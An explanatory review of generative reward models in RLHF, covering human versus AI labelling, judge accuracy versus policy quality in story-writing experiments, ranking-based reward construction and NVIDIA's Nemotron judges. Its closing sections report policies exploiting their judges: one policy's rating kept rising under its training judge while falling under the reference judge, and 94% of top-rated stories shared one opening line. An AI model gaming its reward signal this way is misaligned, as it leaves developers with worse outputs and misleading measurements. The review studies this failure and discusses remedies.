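In the main tests, the team gave its models a principle suited to each part of the benchmark, but the Bradley-Terry model received none. When the direct judge had to use the principle "accuracy of information" throughout, its lead fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Much of the gain therefore depends on someone knowing which principle suits the task. Developers often know this, and they can change the principle without retraining the model.

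The two judges rank in the opposite order in the last column. PrincipleBench contains 487 pairs on which three people agreed that one answer satisfied a principle, such as clarity or lack of repetition, and the other did not. The annotations came from the work behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), so the test data is fairly familiar. All five reasoning judges the team tested scored below all four models that write no reasoning. Four of the five had the handicap of comparing answers in pairs and needing to be right in both orders, but the team's own reasoning judge scored each answer separately and still did worse than the models that write no reasoning.

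Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness because their earlier training rewarded it. Differences in size and starting model could also contribute. A judge that does better on mathematics and factual questions may be worse at extending human judgments about style.

### How many human labels are enough?

The percentage of pairs labelled by people is a poor guide to how much labelling they did, because a developer can lower it by adding AI labels. People labelled 6–7% of the pairs in RLTHF. In the Skywork project, they verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final 26 million. The actual number may be nearer 100,000, since the team reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months.

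RLTHF shows the diminishing returns of human labels most clearly. In one experiment, each round added human labels for 1% of the full dataset. Accuracy on dialogue rose from 75.0% to 79.9% after the first round, then to 82.7%, 84.7%, 87.6% and 87.7% over the next four.

Adding more labels can hurt if they are less reliable. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues required less similarity between annotators' principles, their training set grew from 33,000 to 95,000 examples, but the direct judge's JudgeBench score fell from 76.3% to 72.3%. When they required more similarity than in the original set, only 11,000 examples remained and the score was 73.7%.

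For planning, the Skywork team suggests adding up the cost of each kind of label:

B = c_gold · n_gold + c_silver · n_silver + c_auto · n_auto

At their illustrative prices of $0.50 per gold label, $0.05 per silver label and $0.01 per automatic check, $50,000 could buy 50,000 gold labels, 300,000 silver labels and a million automatic checks, or 100,000 gold labels alone. They suggest that around 100,000 carefully chosen gold labels are enough to train strong reward models for filtering. That figure comes from one project with unusually thorough annotation, and a narrow task might need far fewer.

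### Errors that people never see

The main objection to mixing human and AI labels is that no human checks most of the AI labels before they enter the training set. If the AI labeler has a bias that the human labels don't expose, the reward model learns it, and a larger dataset only makes the bias more consistent.

Using several AI labelers helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 75% of the time would reach 84% by majority vote if their errors were independent, but would stay at 75% if they all made the same mistakes. The Skywork team found something close to the second case when people checked which labels different filters kept and which they reversed. People agreed with one of the company's older reward models on 69% of the labels it kept and 57% of those it reversed, and with another on 72% and 61%. Combining the two gave 71% and 60%, no better than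 the stronger model alone. The reward model trained only on human-verified labels reached 84% and 88%.

A related worry is that the labeler and the policy may share a base model or much of their training text, and so make the same factual errors. If the policy produces a false statement and the labeler rates it highly, training makes the statement more likely. Self-training has a similar weakness, because the judge is trained on its own labels. The evidence here is indirect. RLTHF's loop gained less than a point in five rounds without human labels, which shows that the model's own labels did little to correct its errors but doesn't show that they made the errors worse. In Lee and colleagues' study, a policy improved even when the labeler was the same model, although an average win rate could hide errors that both shared.

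One argument for mixing human and AI labels is that human labels also have faults. People working without language-model tools matched the Skywork team's verified labels on only 81% of objective pairs, and few annotators can check advanced mathematics or code unaided. But if people rely on language models to check facts, the models' mistakes can enter the gold labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences and that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences.

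A developer could measure the remaining bias with a random sample of human labels kept out of training. The labels that RLTHF collects are unsuitable as they stand, because they come from the pairs where the AI is most likely to be wrong and would make it look worse than it is. The Skywork pipeline's human labels are not a random sample either, because its annotators gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy and discarded those they could not decide. At the Skywork team's reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, a random sample of 500 pairs would cost $50 to $350.

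## Does a more accurate generative reward model train a better policy?

The trained judge that scores best on fixed data often doesn't train the best policy, although training a judge on preference labels usually makes it a better source of rewards. Mahan and colleagues left this question open in 2024, and two of them, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov, returned to it in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). They and Raychev trained policies to write short stories, using either direct or reasoning judges to compare the stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed data at every size, but the direct judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings.

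### From Reddit votes to a trained policy

No program can check whether a story is good, so the team needed another way to judge quality. They used LitBench, a dataset that pairs stories Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as preferred. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to act as a direct judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

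This reference judge then replaced human raters, much as the gold reward model did for Gao and colleagues. It labelled about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, and the team used those labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the direct judges with supervised fine-tuning on the labels and the reasoning judges with GRPO.

Some of the original signal is lost at each step. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 83.2% of pairs, and the reference judge matched the Reddit votes on about 79%. If the two judges' errors were independent, the reasoning judge would match the votes about 69% of the time (0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168).

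The smaller judges then trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO. Ordinary DPO works through a fixed set of preference pairs, while online DPO keeps making new ones:

1. The current policy writes two stories for a prompt.
2. The judge compares them twice, with the order swapped the second time.
3. If the two verdicts conflict, the system discards the pair. Otherwise the winner becomes the chosen answer and the loser the rejected one.
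4. The DPO loss adjusts the policy, and the updated policy writes the next stories.

Because of this loop, the judges, which were trained on stories written by people, had to compare stories written by a language model that changed with every update. This is the response shift described earlier, so the experiment tests how well judges handle unfamiliar answers. But it includes no scalar reward model, so it can't show whether generative judges handle them better than scalar ones.

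Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of the policy's stories, and the reference judge compared samples from different runs and stages. A Bradley-Terry model converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess uses. If two policies have ratings R₁ and R₂, the probability that the reference judge prefers a story from the first is

1 / ( 1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400) )

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means winning 85%.

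### The judges' accuracy and the policies' ratings

The reasoning judge's agreement with the reference judge depended heavily on the training method. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter version agreed on 60.0% of held-out pairs. STaR raised this to only 60.7%, imitating rationales from a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. Raychev and colleagues therefore used GRPO for all the reasoning judges in the main experiment. STaR's small gain resembles the 2024 result for STaR-SFT, which did no better on UltraFeedback than the judge it started from.

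The table shows how far the best policy from each direct judge finished ahead of the best policy from the reasoning judge of the same size:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
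| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals account only for uncertainty from the sample of comparisons, not for how much the ratings would change if the team trained the same judges and policies again. The eight settings also aren't fully independent. Four of them use 4-billion-parameter judges, so if one of those judges turned out unusually good or bad by chance, it would affect all four results.

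In a separate set of ratings, where both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at 961 and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. Between steps 320 and 460, the second policy's rating from the reference judge fell from that peak to 501, while its rating from its own training judge kept rising. By the end, the reference judge would have preferred the policy's earlier stories about 85% of the time.

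The team also trained policies with judges that had no preference training. Those policies peaked at 476 with the direct judge and 542 with the reasoning judge, so preference training made both kinds of judge better sources of rewards, and the reasoning judge was the better of the two before training. At step 450, the policy from the untrained reasoning judge was well behind the one from the trained reasoning judge, 414 to 577, but at step 460 it was slightly ahead, 542 to 501. Because ratings move this much between neighbouring samples, any single peak or endpoint is unreliable. The team therefore also averaged the five best samples from each run in the main experiment. The direct judges still led in seven of the eight settings, and their average lead across all eight was 107 points.

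Higher accuracy also did not always produce a better policy among versions of the same judge. The team saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points during a single GRPO run and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300. Both versions had the same format and training method, so neither factor can explain the result. However, the result comes from one judge, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

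Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge gave the best result of all. Among the reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters slightly beat the one with 14 billion, with peaks of 1,507 and 1,451 in the main set of ratings. In a simple formula fitted to the 16 runs in the table, each doubling of a direct judge's size is associated with 136 more Elo points, and each doubling of its policy's size with 176. For reasoning judges, the figures are 116 and 119. The formula has six adjustable numbers, too many for 16 runs, so it describes these results but is a poor basis for predicting others.

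### Why the more accurate judge might do worse

Accuracy counts all of a judge's mistakes equally, but some harm the policy more than others. Random mistakes largely cancel out, while a consistent bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

The DPO loss makes this precise. For a given pair, let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the truly better story than that of the worse one. A correct label gives the loss −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong label gives −log σ(−βΔ). The difference between their gradients is

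β · ∇Δ

where ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to increase Δ. This direction varies from pair to pair, so the damage depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. The judge also determines which pairs reach the policy at all, since the system discards those on which its two verdicts conflict. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation. They did not keep the data they would need to measure it.

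They also suggest that, because GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, a judge may have learned rationales that lead to the right answer on human-written stories but fail on a policy's stories. This would be a consequence of the lucky guesses that worried Zhang and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The team's GRPO recipe included a bonus for correct verdicts when most of a judge's verdicts on a pair were right in both orders, which should have discouraged position bias. The bonus had no real effect because it doubled every correct reward in a group, and GRPO's normalisation removes such scaling. A better recipe might produce a reasoning judge that trains better policies.

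The reference judge is the weakest part of the evidence. It is a Qwen3 model that gives its verdict without reasoning, like the direct judges that did well by its standard. On unfamiliar stories, all these judges may share preferences that came from Qwen3's earlier training and have little to do with Reddit votes. Part of the direct judges' lead would then reflect their resemblance to the reference judge. The 79% agreement with votes doesn't rule this out, because it applies to human-written stories.

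A policy can earn high ratings without writing well. Among the best-rated stories from the 4-billion-parameter policy trained by the direct judge of the same size, 94% began with the same line. A reader would notice the repetition after two or three stories, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt has no access to the policy's other stories.

As a small check, the team had a different and much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, compare the best-rated stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 17 of 40 pairs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The total, 42 of 80, is close to an even split (95% interval 42% to 63%), so it neither confirms nor refutes the reversal. No human readers compared the stories.

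The experiment therefore gives good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs is an unreliable way to choose a judge. It gives much weaker evidence that direct judges train better policies than reasoning judges, and that evidence applies to one model family and one kind of writing.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Online DPO needs only the preferred answer in each pair, but GRPO and PPO need a numerical score for every answer. According to *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), generative reward models lose much of their advantage when their comparisons are converted into scores. The researchers, several of whom also worked on GRAM-R², trained scalar and generative reward models on the same HelpSteer3 labels. The generative models were clearly better at ranking answers, but the policies trained with them were only slightly better.

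The usual way to turn a judge's preference into a reward is to compare each new answer with a reference answer and use the judge's probability for the winning letter. This can work for a direct judge, which might give one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.8. But a reasoning judge writes a rationale before its verdict. If the rationale ends by calling answer A clearer and more accurate, the probability of the letter A will be close to 1, whether A is slightly better or far better.

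Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in a reasoning judge that rates one answer at a time. The probability it assigned to the favourable verdict was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in the remaining 11.7%.

GRPO can turn the remaining differences into misleading rewards. Suppose four answers all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. These differences mean almost nothing, but GRPO normalises the probabilities to +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51. The policy learns to avoid the fourth answer because of a difference of at most 0.02.

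*RRC*, short for ranking-based reward construction, ignores these probabilities and counts wins. In its tournament version, the judge compares every answer to a prompt with every other, and each win earns 0.1. Four answers require six comparisons:

| Answer | Beats | Reward | Value after GRPO's normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | C and D | 0.2 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 0.1 | −0.45 |
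| D | None | 0.0 | −1.34 |

The rewards now separate all four answers, even if the judge was 99% certain of every verdict, but they still don't measure how much better one answer is than the next. The gaps between the rewards stay the same even if A is excellent and the other three are nearly equal.

Verdicts can also form a circle. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair, and A, B and C all beat D. A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. A, B and C each have two wins, so they receive the same reward. To break the circle, the method accepts the most decisive results first. It places A above B, then B above C, which puts A above C. It then discards C's 5–3 win over A because it contradicts that order, and the rewards are again 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing this adjustment lowered the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 0.6 points with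 a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. *RRC* treats circles as errors and gives up a generative judge's ability to represent circular preferences.

A tournament among m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. This number grows roughly with the square of m, not like m log m as the paper describes. The other version of *RRC* compares each new answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers, which a frozen copy of the policy wrote in advance, and gives 0.1 for every anchor it beats. With n anchors, this takes m × n comparisons, which is fewer than the tournament only when n is less than (m − 1)/2. The main experiments used eight answers and eight anchors, so the anchor version made 64 comparisons per prompt, more than twice as many as the tournament.

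Fixed anchors set a stable standard, whereas in a tournament an answer's reward can fall because the policy's other answers have improved. But anchors can become too easy. If a policy beats all eight every time, every answer gets the same reward, and GRPO has no reward differences left to train on.

These are the results for a Llama 3.1 8B policy that reasons before answering, with 8-billion-parameter reward models. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 both report how often an AI judge prefers the policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model:

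| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the fine-tuned starting model) | 27.4% | 6.4% |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% |
| Generative, verdict probability after reasoning | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| Generative, verdict probability without reasoning | 35.1% | 8.0% |
| Generative, tournament | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Generative, tournament with 8 votes | 40.0% | 10.4% |
| Generative, anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% |
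| Generative, anchors with 8 votes | 41.3% | 11.2% |

The paper's abstract reports gains from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. The two starting figures come from different methods, because each is the score of whichever probability method did better on that benchmark. The Arena-Hard v2 gain amounts to about 16 of 500 prompts. For a policy that answers without reasoning first, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was smaller, from 32.3% with the verdict probability after reasoning to 34.8% with anchors and votes.

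Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the team gave the probability method as many judgments as *RRC* used. That method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while a tournament without votes reached 36.4%. The full 8-billion-parameter training run took 8.2 hours with the scalar model, 10.5 with verdict probabilities, 10.6 with anchors and 13.2 with a tournament.

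These results support the claim that a generative judge can train a better policy than a scalar reward model if the training uses its comparisons well. They don't isolate the effect of the generative format, because the generative judges were also trained on people's written reasons for their preferences and the scalar model wasn't. The team used an AI-judged validation set to select the best checkpoint from each run, so the table wouldn't show whether a policy later got worse.

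Collapsed probabilities also cannot explain the reversal that Raychev and colleagues found, because their policies learned from which story won and the judge's confidence never entered the reward. *RRC* never pairs a tournament with a direct judge, and no experiment here shows whether reasoning helps when the method for computing rewards is good.

### NVIDIA's generative judges

NVIDIA uses reasoning judges to train its Nemotron 3 family of open models. The judges for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super both started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to its model card (NVIDIA, 2026), the Super judge reads a conversation and two possible replies. It scores each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking from 1 (the first reply is much better) to 6 (the second is much better).

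The human labels come mainly from HelpSteer3 and votes on Chatbot Arena. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *RLHF (Stage 3)*, the Super judge was also trained on recently collected human preference data. The judge follows written principles, as in RLBFF, so the developers can guide its verdicts on subjects such as safety and the model's identity. The model card describes the labels as a mixture of human and synthetic.

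For Nano, NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO and a reward that measures how close its numbers come to the labels:

reward = − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

with a further penalty of 10 for a badly formatted judgment. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge predicts 4, 3 and 3, its reward is −2. Three random numbers would all be correct only about once in 150 attempts, so lucky guesses are much rarer than with a plain verdict.

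The Nano policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with its two neighbours, which took 16. Each answer appeared once in the first position and once in the second, to reduce position bias. Its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

When two neighbouring answers had equal scores, the ranking broke the tie. If both scored 4 and the ranking was 2, the first answer's score became 4 + (3.5 − 2) = 5.5 and the second's became 2.5. The formula can exaggerate differences. These tied answers end up three points apart, while a pair the judge scored 4 and 3 is only one point apart.

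The policy's reasoning also grew much longer during this training, even though the judge was given only the final answers. NVIDIA added a bonus for answers and reasoning that were short compared with others for the same prompt. Verbosity then fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

For Super, the judge supplied rewards during a broad reinforcement learning stage that also used automatic checks, then provided the main reward in a final RLHF stage. NVIDIA applied a small KL penalty only in the final stage, to preserve abilities from earlier training.

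The newest recipe, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published this month, replaces the circle by comparing every answer from the policy with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, another open model. In a circle, an answer may score well because its neighbours happen to be poor. A fixed opponent removes that luck, much as *RRC*'s anchors do. The judge scores each answer on several criteria, and the reward is the average of those scores instead of a single overall rating. NVIDIA also trained the judge to reason more briefly, which made policy training substantially faster.

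This RLHF stage produces a specialist "alignment teacher", and the final Super 3.5 model learns from it along with specialists in reasoning, software and vision. A weakness in the judge can therefore pass through the alignment teacher to the final model, although that teacher is only one of several influences. Learning from several specialists resembles the method in *RM-OPD*, where a student judge learned from specialist judges.

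NVIDIA's measurements provide little evidence about whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. During training, the Nano judge improved on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test set. Nano averaged 67.7% on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 57.8% for a Qwen3 model of similar size, but the two models differ in far more than their judges. For the 3.5 models, the developers used an internal chat benchmark to assess the effect of RLHF. Their accounts of this training include no comparison of policies trained with judges of different accuracy, or with a generative judge and a scalar reward model. NVIDIA's continued use of generative judges shows they are practical at scale, but doesn't show how much they contribute to the policy's performance.

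### When policies exploit their judges

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policies became larger and more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or less capable one. Reasoning judges reduced this over-optimization, but substantial failures remained.

The story-writing experiment shows a similar pattern. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues caution that the ratings alone can't establish this. With the direct judge, larger policies received higher ratings.

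NVIDIA responded mainly by building a stronger judge from the Ultra model itself and training it on more data. This is consistent with the benefits of size that Raychev et al. and Gao et al. found. The approach is expensive because the judge has to improve as the policy does.

The Ultra team also divided RLHF into several rounds. After each one, they tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and assembled new data to address the weaknesses they found. Since the judge follows written principles, they could change what it rewarded in the next round without retraining it. A policy could still keep faults that the benchmarks don't reveal.

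A tighter limit on drift is a less dependable remedy. In online DPO, the coefficient β sets that limit, and a higher β makes it tighter. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a chosen story by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, so further training can reduce it only slightly. With β at 0.02, the loss is still 0.51, so training continues to push the two apart. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β with a direct judge. The loosest limit, β = 0.002, produced the highest peak rating from the reference judge, 1,122 compared with 357 at β = 0.1. These runs were shorter than the main ones, and a policy with such a loose limit might have deteriorated later.

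Developers can also stop training before the decline if they measure quality with something other than the judge that supplies the rewards. In the 4-billion-parameter run with the reasoning judge, keeping the policy from step 320 would have avoided the 302-point drop by step 460. An AI evaluator can make such checks cheaply and often, but one from the same model family may miss the same faults as the training judge. Having people compare answers periodically would help catch those faults, including ones that appear only when someone reads many answers together, such as a repeated opening line.
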